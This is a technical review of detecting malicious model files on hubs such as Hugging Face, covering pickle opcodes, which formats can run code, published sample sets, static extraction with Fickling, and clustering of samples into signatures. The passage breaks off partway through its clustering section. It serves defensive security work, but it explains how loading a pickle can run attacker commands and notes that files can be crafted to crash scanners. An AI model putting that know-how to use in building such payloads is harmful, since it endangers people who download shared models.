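# Clustering and signature generation for detecting malicious model files on public model hubs

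## How a model file can run code, and what a signature is

People share trained AI models as files, and some kinds of model file can run code on the computer that opens them. Attackers upload such files to public sites, and so do security researchers testing what those sites let through. One way to find these files is to look for code they share with known malicious samples. Analysts group the samples by shared code, derive a pattern that identifies each group, and search the whole site for those patterns. The method comes from package registries, which are public sites that distribute software, such as npm for JavaScript. Malicious uploads there often reuse one another's code. It is less obvious that malicious model files do, and the method is of little use for finding them if they don't.

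### Hubs and loading

A model hub is a public site where people upload and download trained models, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or ModelScope. Hugging Face is by far the largest. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, compared with 5,932 on Kaggle and 5,749 on ModelScope. About a year later, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) put Hugging Face's total at more than 1.8 million.

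Users usually load a model through a program that calls a function such as `from_pretrained` with the name of a repository (the folder in which an uploader keeps a model's files). The library then fetches the files and rebuilds the model from them. Programmers call saving a model serialisation and rebuilding it deserialisation, or loading. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, loads them with `torch.load()`, which reads the file, reconstructs the model's structure, restores the numbers learned in training and returns a model ready for use. If the file also contains an attacker's code, that code runs without any further action by the user. It has the same privileges as the program that loaded the model (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*).

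### The pickle machine

PyTorch's usual file is a ZIP archive containing a pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in serialisation format, and a pickle is more a program than a record of data. It consists of instructions called opcodes, which a small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, executes once each in order, without loops or conditions. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, and each opcode adds values to the top or removes them. When the program stops, the user gets back the object on top of the stack.

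Most opcodes only put data on the stack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* prints the full program for one saved sentence of text. The program has five harmless instructions, which state the format version, give a length, load the text, store it for later use, and stop.

Rebuilding other objects requires calling Python code. Pickle has no opcode for a complex number, so when a program saves 3+4i, the pickle stores instructions to find Python's built-in `complex` and call it with 3 and 4. These are the machine's steps, with some bookkeeping left out.

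| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, twice | Adds two pieces of text | "builtins", "complex" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names off and imports what they refer to | `complex` |
| BINFLOAT, twice | Adds two numbers | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | Packs the numbers into one set of arguments | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| REDUCE | Calls `complex` with those arguments | 3+4i |
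| STOP | Returns the top of the stack | |

Here `complex` is a callable, a Python function or class that a pickle can name and invoke. STACK_GLOBAL and the older GLOBAL import callables, and REDUCE invokes them. A handful of other opcodes also matter for security. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) lists several that create an instance of a class, a few that change the contents of existing objects, and BUILD, which restores an object's saved state and can call one of the object's methods in doing so. Benign models also use all of these opcodes.

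The standard machine will call any function the file names. If `complex` is replaced with the name of a function that runs operating-system commands, and its argument with a command, the opcodes stay the same but loading the file runs that command. Python's *pickle* documentation opens by warning about this and advises users never to unpickle data from a source they do not trust.

According to the same documentation, pickle stores a function by name only, without its code, so the function must already exist on the machine that loads the file. An attacker therefore can't deliver a harmful function of their own just by pickling it. Attackers commonly get around this by naming a built-in function that executes text as Python and supplying the program as text. Hugging Face demonstrates the method with a harmless printed message. In one repository that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, the argument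 to a single call was an entire Python script. An analyst who wants code to compare will mostly find it in the arguments, while the opcodes around it look much like those of any other pickle. Some files will contain little to compare, only one imported function and one short command.

### Which formats can carry code

Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 model formats by their exposure to injected code. The most exposed were pickle, the closely related joblib, dill and cloudpickle, and marshal, a more primitive Python format. All of these can run arbitrary Python code when a file is loaded.

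Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a different weak point. Its Lambda layer lets a developer use any Python function as a layer in a network; the example in Keras' *Lambda layer* documentation squares its input. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, which the documentation describes as potentially unsafe. Unlike a pickle, the saved file contains the function's own code. Since version 2.13, Keras has refused by default to load a Lambda layer from its newest file format, but the CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned that the check did not cover models saved in the older formats.

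Opinions differ more about whether model files can run code in TensorFlow, Google's framework. It stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which can read and write files. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that these operations cannot directly issue system commands, so they flagged the models that used them but did not investigate further. TensorFlow's security policy, however, describes models as programs and tells users to assume that loading an untrusted graph amounts to running arbitrary code. The policy seems more accurate, since Ali and Case cite later research in which researchers abused legitimate TensorFlow operations to run code and gain shell access.

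Safetensors is one of the safer formats, and Hugging Face released it in 2022 for that purpose. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no way to name a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format for distributing models on the Hub. GGUF, a popular format for running language models, also restricts a file to predefined content.

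Two of the "not vulnerable" ratings in the 2024 taxonomy need qualifying. Kellas and colleagues say that ONNX, an exchange format that works across frameworks, has operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though they knew of no real attack. Array files from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, normally hold only numbers but can also hold pickled Python objects. Qin and colleagues had to check whether loading such files required pickle, because the file extension does not show this.

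Most malicious models that investigators find still use pickle. Of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues identified on Hugging Face, 76 used pickle or a variant and the other 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month for roughly two years. In their last measurement, in March 2025, they counted 16,661 such repositories, about 44.9% of which contained a pickle file. Users downloaded repositories that offered only pickle more than 400 million times a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion downloads, but download counts don't show which format users loaded.

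Qin and colleagues more recently found pickle in a much smaller share of repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). But they included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study included popular repositories of any age. They also verified doubtful files, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. The verification probably explains little of the drop, because it excluded only 580 of the 10,125 files that looked like pickles. More likely, people publishing new models have largely moved away from pickle, while a large stock of older pickle models remains online and in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

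A scan of a hub's recent uploads therefore covers a quite different population of files from a scan of the whole hub.

### Signatures and denylists

The payload is the part of a malicious file that does harm or demonstrates that harm could be done. It is typically a call and its arguments in a pickle, and the function inside a Lambda layer in a Keras file. A file that only demonstrates an attack, with no intended victim, is called a proof of concept, and hubs host many of these.

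Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from the npm work of Ohm, Kempf and colleagues (2020), *Supporting the Detection of Software Supply Chain Attacks through Unsupervised Signature Generation*. A cluster is a group of samples that an algorithm or an analyst has judged similar. A fingerprint is a hash, a short value of fixed length computed from a fragment of code. Matching fragments produce matching hashes, so a program can look up a fragment in an index of millions without comparing it to each one. Which fragments match depends on what goes into the hash. Ohm and colleagues compute theirs from the abstract syntax tree, which represents the structure of a piece of code, and leave out the names, so renaming a variable doesn't change the hash.

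A signature is a set of fingerprints or patterns that marks a file as related to known malicious samples. In the npm scheme, a file matches a signature if they share even one fingerprint, and a match is only grounds for suspicion until a person has looked at the code.

A signature can also be a YARA rule. YARA is a pattern-matching tool that malware analysts use widely. According to its documentation, a rule contains strings of text or bytes and a true-or-false condition that decides whether a file matches. For example, an analyst might list two unusual phrases from a known malicious script and require that both occur. Zhao and colleagues used YARA rules to catch patterns such as malicious shell commands, which a list of Python functions cannot describe.

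A denylist is a list of forbidden callables. A scanner that uses one reports any file that refers to any of them, regardless of who made the file or what the call is for. Hugging Face does something close to this on its Hub, where it extracts the imports from each uploaded pickle without running the file and highlights the suspicious ones.

Forbidding functions by name can cause many false alarms. For example, Hugging Face labels `getattr`, which looks up a part of an object by name, as unsafe. The label is partly justified, because `getattr` can give access to dangerous functions. But Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in pickle models and found no malicious use when they inspected the arguments. A scanner that forbids `getattr` would flag all of these uses, while a signature built from known malicious scripts would pass over them unless it had picked up some harmless code by mistake.

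If two files both call a forbidden command function, one with a script that analysts have seen before and one with a new script, the denylist catches both, while the signature catches only the first. But the signature also connects that file to earlier samples and perhaps to whoever made them. Ohm and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures find variations of known malicious code but miss entirely new code. Attackers can evade both kinds of detector.

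In practice, signatures and denylists overlap. For example, a YARA rule whose only string is the name of a callable is a denylist with one entry. It is more useful to distinguish rules by whether they describe a capability or a particular piece of code.

An allowlist, unlike a denylist, permits only the callables on it. Fickling, a pickle analysis tool, can enforce one during loading, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, and PickleBall, a restricted loader built by Kellas and colleagues, computes one for each library. Allowlists need no knowledge of past attacks, but they also block harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 contained at least one model that PyTorch's default list would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off so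 that their models load.

### The order of the work

To detect malicious model files by their shared code, an analyst first collects known or suspected samples and decides which are malicious. The analyst then extracts the code from each file without running it and groups the samples with similar code. For each group, the analyst builds a signature from fragments that its members share and harmless files lack. A program scans the hub for files that match, and a person reviews the matches. Ohm and colleagues based their version on what analysts already did by hand, and they automated the grouping, the signature generation and the scan. They recommend repeating the procedure periodically, because other methods keep finding new samples and the quality of the signatures is limited by the samples used to build them.

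## Collecting samples and deciding which are malicious

Four research groups have published sets of malicious model files, each containing at most about 150. Anyone building signatures can start from these sets or repeat the groups' searches. The groups found their files in different ways and disagree about what counts as malicious, and many of the files are tests rather than attacks.

### The published sets

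Zhao and colleagues found their 91 models with MalHug, a scanner they ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug first looks for functions on a list of risky ones. It then extracts the code and checks, for instance, whether information about the user's computer could end up in a network request. Researchers reviewed the results by hand and sorted them by behavior, mainly into remote control, theft of sensitive information and proofs of concept. The uploads date from March 2022 to June 2024, and the samples are on GitHub.

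In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) listed 555,755 Hugging Face repositories and analyzed the 4,023 with the most downloads by monitoring models as they loaded. They counted a model as malicious if it performed a dangerous operation, such as opening a network socket or running a command.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall, their restricted loader, on malicious files. They took 82 that MalHug or Casey's scanner had found on Hugging Face, and wrote two more to show that scanners can miss such files.

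They also collected 252 harmless files. They manually reviewed 400 popular pickle models, identified 16 libraries that load such models, and, for each library, gathered models with at least 100 downloads a month. They acknowledge that a popular model could still be malicious, so as a partial check they looked at scanner results and investigated any unexpected callables that came up in testing.

The 252 harmless files are less varied than 252 unrelated files would be. Two libraries account for 127 of them, and ten models appear twice, at the same version, because the list includes them under two libraries. The set therefore gives an analyst less evidence about whether a code fragment also occurs in harmless models.

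For *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) labeled their own data because they didn't fully trust any existing tool. They collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, translated each into equivalent Python code without running it, and looked for operations that loading a model doesn't require. They labeled 79 files malicious and 648 harmless. They don't explain how they chose the files, but this can't be a random sample of the hub because 11% of the files are malicious.

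The newest samples come from Ali and Case. Their detector, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records its requests to the operating system. It flags a model only if the requests match one of 195 patterns of harmful behavior, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. Their main list has 41 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They kept ModelShield running until August 19 and found another 105.

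### What the sets leave out

Each set contains only what its collection method could find. In MalHug, TensorFlow models and model files that used none of the functions on its list never reached the later checks. Casey and colleagues looked only at the most popular repositories, but most malicious uploads are probably elsewhere. Of the 41 models on Ali and Case's list, 35 had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

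The bias matters most for PickleBall's set, because other groups now use it as a benchmark. Of its 84 malicious files, 82 were included because one of two scanners had already flagged them. The set therefore over-represents files those scanners can detect, and a new detector that works similarly will probably perform better on the set than on the hub. Kellas and colleagues call the set a best-effort collection and say it does not cover every kind of malicious behavior.

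The two scanners at least miss different kinds of behavior. Casey's scanner reacts to four system calls, which cover running programs, making network connections and changing file permissions, but it ignores file reads and writes. When Kellas and colleagues ran it on their finished set, it caught 44 of the 84 malicious files, so a set built from that scanner alone would have been much narrower.

Ali and Case tried to measure what their method missed. They ran four other scanners on 10,000 models and inspected the 565 flagged files by hand. Only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the other three, two crashed before their payloads could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Eight files are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the experiment can't reveal malicious files that all five tools miss.

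All four sets come from Hugging Face. Apart from MalHug's 15 Keras models, almost all the files are pickle-based, so analysts have very little data for building Keras signatures.

### Overlap between the sets

PickleBall's and MalHug's sample sets share files. Kellas and colleagues name MalHug as one of PickleBall's two sources and thank a MalHug developer for sharing samples. They don't say how many of the 82 files came from each source, but their test of Casey's scanner gives a rough lower bound for MalHug. The scanner missed 40 files, one of which Kellas and colleagues had written themselves. If it behaved as it had in the original study, the other 39 must have come from MalHug. The two sets are therefore not independent tests of a detector.

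The overlap between SafePickle's dataset and PickleBall's is less clear. Ohayon and colleagues train a classifier on their own files and test it on PickleBall's, which they describe as independently sourced. But both groups collected from Hugging Face, and SafePickle doesn't report a check for files in common. If many files appear in both datasets, the test is easier than it looks.

They also report 82 malicious and 255 harmless files in PickleBall's set, while Kellas and colleagues report 84 and 252. Leaving out the two files that Kellas and colleagues wrote would explain the difference in malicious files but not in harmless ones. In the same paper, a small extra set of real malware is listed as 12 files in one place, six in another and five in a table, and the description fits five. These discrepancies are minor, but with so few samples a handful of files can shift a result by several percentage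 points.

The 41 models on Ali and Case's main list were uploaded in 2026, so they can't be in MalHug's or PickleBall's set. They could still contain code copied from older samples.

### How many samples are tests

Ali and Case ran all 84 of PickleBall's malicious files, which provides the best evidence of what those files do. ModelShield flagged 47 of them, and Ali and Case worked out why it did not flag the other 37.

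| What Ali and Case found | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran, but only printed text | 16 |
| Ran, but only wrote a file to a harmless location | 4 |
| Ran without harmful behavior in some other way | 3 |
| Failed because of a coding mistake or a missing file | 4 |
| Needed software packages that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| Had a payload for Windows only | 4 |
| Contained no payload, so the malicious label was a mistake | 1 |

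This is milder than one would expect from the PickleBall paper, which lists access to sensitive files, network connections and reverse shells among the payloads. (A reverse shell connects to another computer and gives whoever controls that computer a command line on the victim's machine.) The 20 files that only print text or write to a harmless location, including one that creates a file called YOUAREHACKED.txt, are almost certainly proofs of concept. So at least about a quarter of the malicious files are proofs of concept, and probably more, because some of the 47 flagged files may be too.

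Ali and Case have an interest in explaining their misses this way. But their explanations are specific enough for others to check, and ModelShield flagged the five files with missing packages after Ali and Case installed the packages.

One of the three files in the "some other way" row may reflect a real disagreement. According to Ali and Case, the file has only benign imports and uses NumPy's array loader to rebuild an array from bytes in memory. But Kellas and colleagues say that three of their samples load further payloads through functions of this kind. If both groups are describing the same file, they disagree about whether it is malicious.

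Tests make up an even larger share of Ali and Case's own list. At least 28 of the 41 models come from seven accounts, which uploaded nine, six, four, three, two, two and two of them. Twenty-two of the repository names mention a scanner, and four more mention a bypass. Including names that indicate a proof of concept, remote code execution or a security test in some other way, the total is at least 35 of 41. The most downloaded model, with 192 downloads, is one of the declared scanner tests.

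Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and two of the 105 they found later. One of the first two opened a reverse shell, and the other gathered information about the computer and sent it out.

A name is weak evidence of what an uploader intended, though. Both of those real-world samples have "test" in the account or repository name, but an attacker can call anything a test. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from a single account that were labeled "for research use" with a warning not to download them. But the models opened working connections to outside servers, and their reverse shells pointed to places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. An analyst who excluded every self-declared test would have excluded these models.

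### Any unexpected code, or only harm

Most of the groups count a file as malicious if it runs code that a model does not need. Kellas and colleagues describe their malicious samples as calling functions unrelated to rebuilding the model, and Ohayon and colleagues look for operations that loading does not need. Zhao and colleagues say that proofs of concept pose no direct harm but still include them as a category of malicious behavior. Under this rule, a file that prints a greeting is malicious. An analyst can apply the rule by reading the code without running it, and the result does not depend on the analyst's computer.

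Ali and Case count only observable harm as malicious, to avoid the false alarms that denylists cause. Casey and colleagues similarly look for dangerous operations. But a label based on behavior depends on where the file runs. The five PickleBall files with missing packages were flagged only after Ali and Case changed the software on the machine, and the four Windows payloads stayed unflagged because the test machines ran Linux.

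The number of malicious samples depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined. PickleBall's set has 83 malicious files if any unexpected code counts, excluding the one file with no payload. It has 52 if only files flagged by ModelShield count, including the five it flagged later.

Requiring harm also doesn't separate attacks from tests, since Ali and Case's list includes many declared tests. ModelShield treats starting a shell or contacting an outside server as harmful, regardless of who wrote the file or why. This rule is sometimes hard to defend because it depends more on how a file acts on the computer than on how much damage it does. Ali and Case count one of the 41 models as malicious for running an operating-system command that usually creates an empty file, but they don't count the four PickleBall files that write harmless files directly from Python.

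Some researchers skip this decision and rely on a scanner's flags. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, study 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database. The flags suit their study of how developers use models that carry a public warning, but they would be a poor starting point for building signatures. Only eight of the 565 flagged files that Ali and Case inspected were malicious. They also report that 84% of the models that Casey's scanner flagged were false positives.

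### What the labels do to later clusters

A broad rule for which files count as malicious gives the analyst more files to group, but many of the extra ones contain almost no code. Two files that print one line of text may look alike only because there are few ways to do that, so the analyst can't use a cluster of such files to infer who made them.

Tests can also produce clusters that look like large campaigns. One account uploaded nine of the 41 models on Ali and Case's list, more than any other account. If those nine share a template, they will form a cluster with more than a fifth of the samples, and its signature will mostly match more of the same tester's work. Labeling by observable harm doesn't prevent this, because all nine met that standard.

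The tests may still be worth keeping, because attackers can learn from them. One of the two real-world samples among the 41 used a packaging method that academic researchers had already published, and Ali and Case believe this was its first documented use outside research. This shows that an idea from research was used in an attack, but not that attackers copy testers' code. If they did, signatures built from the tests would be useful.

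Even one mislabeled file could cause false matches, and PickleBall's set of 84 has one clear example. In the npm scheme, one shared fingerprint is enough for a match, so harmless code from that file could make a signature match every legitimate model that contains the same code. Removing fragments that also occur in known harmless files would help, provided the harmless set includes models of that type.

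Zhao and colleagues' approach looks the most useful for clustering among those published. They keep proofs of concept in the set but give them their own category. An analyst can then cluster all the files together, see whether attacks share code with proofs of concept, and still tell which clusters contain only proofs of concept.

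## Extracting the code from a model file without running it

To compare samples, analysts need the code inside each file. Loading a file would run the payload, so they read the file's instructions and work out what they would do. The most detailed published procedure is the one used by MalHug, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues ran on a copy of Hugging Face.

### From a PyTorch file to suspicious code

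MalHug first extracts the pickle, typically a file named `data.pkl`, from the PyTorch archive. It then analyzes the pickle with pickletools, a standard Python module that lists the opcodes in readable form without executing them.

It then searches the list for six opcodes that import callables, call functions or create instances of classes. Zhao and colleagues chose the six after checking every pickle opcode by hand. The search probably rules out few models, because when Kellas and colleagues traced harmless models from 16 libraries, the models from every library called at least two different functions.

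If the pickle contains any of the six opcodes, MalHug uses Fickling to convert it into an abstract syntax tree, then extracts arguments that look like code from the function calls in the tree. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a repository named `MustEr/gpt2-elite`, the pickle passes a complete script to an imported function that runs Python code. MalHug keeps the script for further analysis and leaves out the instructions that rebuild the model. This suits clustering because unrelated PyTorch models share many of those instructions and would look alike if an analyst compared whole pickles.

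Some of the extracted arguments are not Python code. Leaving aside `getattr`, Zhao and colleagues list 78 uses of risky functions in pickle models. Of these, 57 run or compile Python code, 18 run an operating-system command, and three open a web page. The counts include harmless uses, so they are only a rough guide to malicious files, but an analyst will probably recover Python from most samples and a bare command from a sizeable minority. The bare commands have no Python AST to compare.

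### How Fickling decompiles a pickle

The security company Trail of Bits introduced its tool Fickling in *Never a dill moment* (2021). Fickling contains its own version of the pickle machine, which executes a pickle symbolically. When the pickle calls a function, Fickling writes the call as a line of Python instead of running it, and uses a variable to stand for the result. By the end of the pickle, these lines form a Python program that would build the same object as the pickle.

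Trail of Bits demonstrates this with a short list containing a number, a piece of text and a small dictionary. The list's pickle has 15 opcodes, which Fickling reduces to one line that assigns the list to a variable named `result`. Trail of Bits then adds code that prints a greeting when the file loads. The decompiled program now has an extra line that passes the greeting code as text to a function that runs text as Python, and stores the return value in a variable the program never uses. Fickling treats an unused result like this as a warning sign, according to its current documentation (Trail of Bits' *Fickling*, 2026).

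Fickling's AST contains one function call with the greeting code as a string argument, and it doesn't show the structure of the code inside that string. An analyst who wants to compare two scripts by structure therefore has to parse the extracted string as a second Python program. MalHug does something similar, building graphs from each extracted script that trace the order of its instructions and how data moves between them.

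### Keras Lambda layers

In the older HDF5 file format, Keras stores a description of the model as JSON, a common text format for structured data. MalHug reads this description layer by layer, looking for Lambda layers.

MalHug takes the bytecode stored in each Lambda layer and adds a header with the Python version, because bytecode differs between Python releases. The result is a compiled Python file, from which existing decompilers can recover equivalent source code. This source is the function itself, so an analyst can parse it directly without extracting a script from an argument. Zhao and colleagues found 72 Lambda layers to inspect.

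MalHug extracts no code from TensorFlow models, so the 35 uses of risky operations that it flagged give an analyst nothing to group.

### Turning the whole pickle into Python

Ohayon and colleagues built a similar tool, Pickle2py, to label the files in their SafePickle dataset. The tool uses code from PickleScan, an open-source scanner, to search a model file for pickles. Fickling then converts each pickle into an AST, and a standard Python function turns the AST into source code.

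MalHug extracts only the suspicious arguments, whereas Pickle2py returns the entire program. The full program gives a reviewer more context, and because it is ordinary Python, any tool for analyzing Python source can process it. Ohayon and colleagues suggest giving it to a language model, for example. For clustering, though, an analyst would still have to separate the payload from the code that rebuilds the model.

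Ohayon and colleagues report that MalHug's conversion code isn't available, and they describe their own experimental code as proprietary. But the main components are public, so rebuilding the extraction step should be fairly easy. Both tools depend on Fickling, so neither can recover source code from a pickle that Fickling can't interpret.

### Import lists, source code and opcode counts

Published detectors mainly represent a pickle as a list of the callables it imports, as recovered source code or an AST, or as a set of opcode frequencies.

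PickleScan relies on the import list. Its documentation, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows it reporting that a malicious model imports a function for running text as Python, and counting one dangerous import. The result doesn't include the text that the function would run. Two files with the same import could contain the same script, two unrelated scripts, or a script and a harmless one-line message.

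An import list can also overstate what a file does, because a pickle can import a callable without calling it. In harmless models from the image-recognition library YOLOv11, Kellas and colleagues saw 63 different imports, but the models called only 11 functions. An import that the pickle never calls can still be unsafe because, as Trail of Bits points out, importing a Python module runs the code in that module.

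Recovered source keeps the function names, the arguments and the order of the calls. If the file fetches more code from elsewhere when it runs, the analyst recovers only the code that does the fetching.

Ohayon and colleagues' classifier uses opcode frequencies alone. They count how often each opcode occurs in a file and divide by the total number of opcodes:

$$f_i = \frac{\text{count}(\text{opcode}_i)}{\sum_j \text{count}(\text{opcode}_j)}$$

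Here $f_i$ is the share of opcode $i$, and a file's shares add up to 1. Pickle has 68 opcodes, so the vector has at most 68 numbers. Ohayon and colleagues dropped the opcodes that never occurred in their dataset.

For example, the pickle for the complex number 3+4i has ten opcodes, counting the two opening instructions but not the ones that store values for later use: PROTO, FRAME, SHORT_BINUNICODE twice, STACK_GLOBAL, BINFLOAT twice, TUPLE2, REDUCE and STOP. SHORT_BINUNICODE and BINFLOAT each have a share of 0.2, and the other six each have a share of 0.1.

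The table compares this pickle with one that builds a different complex number and one that calls Python's `pow` function to raise 3 to the power of 4.

| Representation | 3+4i | 5+6i | 3 to the power of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import list | `complex` | `complex` | `pow` |
| Recovered source | `complex(3.0, 4.0)` | `complex(5.0, 6.0)` | `pow(3.0, 4.0)` |
| Opcode vector | Two shares of 0.2, six of 0.1 | The same | The same |

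The import list distinguishes `pow` from `complex` but doesn't distinguish between the two complex numbers. The opcode vector is identical for all three files because it contains neither function names nor arguments. It also omits the order of the opcodes.

Dividing by the total makes long and short files easier to compare, but it creates problems for clustering. A payload of ten opcodes in a model with 1,000 others accounts for about 1% of the vector, so two files with the same payload can have quite different vectors if their models differ. Two tiny files that each make one short call may also have the same vector even if they have nothing else in common.

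Opcode vectors are quick to compute and need only a list of opcodes, so an analyst can calculate them for some pickles that Fickling can't decompile. They may be enough for a classifier if malicious and harmless files tend to have different proportions of opcodes. But an analyst looking for shared code needs the recovered source, because neither of the other representations contains the payload.

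### When extraction fails

A tool may not support a file's format, may hit an opcode or archive structure it can't parse, or may run out of time. In each case the analyst has learned nothing about whether the file is malicious, so the right label is "unscanned".

Even a few failures can affect a result. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's default allowlist affected 219 of 1,426 repositories (15.4%), but this excludes another 74 that failed to download or that Fickling couldn't trace. Depending on what those 74 contained, the true figure for all 1,500 could be between 14.6% and 19.5%. Readers can calculate this range only because Kellas and colleagues reported the failures.

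Results are harder to interpret when researchers count a tool's failures as right or wrong answers. Ali and Case ran Fickling on PickleBall's sample set and reported that it caught two of the 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 harmless ones. They explain that Fickling failed to parse PyTorch archives and crashed on opcodes it didn't support. Many of these results are probably failures rather than judgments about the files, but Ali and Case don't explain why failures would lead to misses on malicious files and false alarms on harmless ones.

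How they ran Fickling may also have mattered. Trail of Bits lists eight PyTorch file layouts that Fickling can recognize, but this feature is in a separate module that requires an optional installation. MalHug and Pickle2py largely avoid the problem by extracting the pickle from the archive before passing it to Fickling.

Ohayon and colleagues ran a different version of Fickling on nearly the same files and reported that it caught 88.24% of the malicious ones. They recorded each scan as malicious, benign or failed. They count 82 malicious files, but no whole number out of 82 gives 88.24%, so the percentage must cover only some of them, probably those that Fickling managed to parse. If so, much of the gap between 2% and 88% comes from how the two groups counted failures, and neither figure is a good measure of how well Fickling recognizes malicious code.

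Time-outs can distort results in the same way. Ali and Case report that Promptfoo's scanner, ModelAudit, detected 38 of their 41 malicious models. It hung on the other three, so it apparently didn't judge any of the 41 to be clean. A scan of a whole hub needs a time limit to get past such files. Ali and Case gave their own detector 300 seconds per model and skipped files larger than 5 gigabytes. Their slowest inspection took 298.63 seconds, so the limit probably cut off others.

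Most scanners already report failures separately. When a command-line program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which other programs can read. Protect AI's *ModelScan* returns 0 if it found nothing, 1 if it found a problem, 2 if the scan failed and 3 if it received no files it supports. It can also list the files it skipped. PickleScan has a separate code for failed scans. So does ModelAudit, which counts time-outs as failures, according to Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*. A commercial scanner described in Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* reports "error" when a scan reaches no verdict, and counts skipped files separately from scanned ones.

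Software that calls a scanner can lose this information. *securegit 0.8.5*, a Rust package, can run ModelScan and collect its findings. If ModelScan returns 3, securegit produces an empty list, just as it would after a successful scan that found nothing. An empty list makes sense for a folder with no models, but a folder with a model in an unsupported format gets the same result, and anyone reading only the list would think that model was clean.

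Treating failed scans as clean is especially risky because malicious files may well fail more often than harmless ones. Attackers can make files that load normally but cause a scanner's parser to fail. A scan can also finish without an error and still miss code. Ohayon and colleagues describe a malicious file whose import list looked like that of an ordinary model, even though loading it ran an operating-system command.

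A code signature can't match a file from which the analyst has extracted no code, so a program that records only matches and non-matches will record every unreadable model as a non-match. Analysts also use a set of harmless files to remove harmless fragments from signatures. Unreadable files in that set contribute no code fragments, so it covers less harmless code than its size suggests, and more harmless fragments can remain in the signatures.

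## Grouping samples by shared code

Once analysts have extracted the code from known malicious samples, they can look for samples that share it. The simplest method finds only exact copies. Methods that tolerate small changes find more related samples but can also group unrelated ones. Almost all published evidence on how well these methods work comes from package registries.

### Exact copies

A program can find exact copies by hashing each sample and grouping those with the same hash. Sejfia and Schäfer built this method into Amalfi, a detector described in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022). They had noticed that attackers often publish the same package under several names, so Amalfi leaves the package's name and version number out of the hash. Any other difference, even an extra space, produces a different hash.

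Amalfi scanned the 96,287 package versions published on npm in one week of 2021. Three classifiers trained on labeled examples found most of the malicious packages, and a hash check found copies of known malicious packages that the classifiers missed. On the first day, one classifier found 13 malicious packages and the hash check added another 22. On most other days, the hash check added few or none. It takes little compute, though, and raises no false alarms as long as the original sample really is malicious.

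Hashing whole files would work less well for models. A model file also contains the numbers learned in training, so the same payload in two different models gives two different hashes. Hashing only the extracted payload avoids this problem, but the hash still changes if an attacker changes the server address in a script.

### How ACME compares two packages

Ohm and colleagues wanted to group packages even when attackers had slightly modified the code. Their method, ACME, stands for "AST Clustering using MCL to mimic Expertise", where MCL is the Markov Cluster Algorithm.

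ACME splits each package into its functions and turns each function into an abstract syntax tree. It treats code outside any function as one extra function. It then compares trees by their edit distance, the smallest number of nodes that must be added, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

For example, renaming `n` to `count` in a function that returns `n + 1` leaves the distance at 0, because ACME ignores names. Adding a line that calls `log(n)` adds four nodes (the statement, the call, the called function's name and its argument), so the distance becomes 4.

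The distance between two packages is the smallest distance between any function in one and any function in the other:

$$d(A,B) = \min_{f \in A,\; g \in B} \text{TED}(f,g)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the packages, $f$ and $g$ are functions in them, and TED is the tree edit distance. Taking the minimum makes sense because the malicious code is often a small part of a package. If an attacker puts the same malicious function into two otherwise different packages, the distance between the packages is 0.

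The distance is also 0 if two unrelated packages contain the same harmless function, because ACME compares all functions, whether or not they are malicious. This might be less of a problem for model files, because tools such as MalHug can extract the suspicious script from the model before any comparison.

ACME can match copies that differ in spacing, comments, names or a few statements, but not code that does the same job with a different structure. It also can't compare packages in different programming languages, because each language has its own kind of syntax tree.

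Ohm and colleagues found that comparing functions as plain text gave consistently worse results than comparing trees. They also tried program dependence graphs, which record how the statements in a function depend on one another, but these were slow and performed below average.

### The Markov Cluster Algorithm

The distances show which packages are similar, but the analyst still has to decide where one group ends and another begins. Suppose samples A, B and C share one malicious script, and D, E and F share another. C and D also happen to contain the same harmless function. A program that links similar samples will link every pair within each family, but it will also link C to D.

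The simplest rule is to put every linked pair in the same group, which produces groups called connected components. In this example, the rule puts all six samples together because a path of links connects A to F. A single accidental link is enough to merge two families of any size, a problem known as chaining. Such links become more likely as the number of samples grows.

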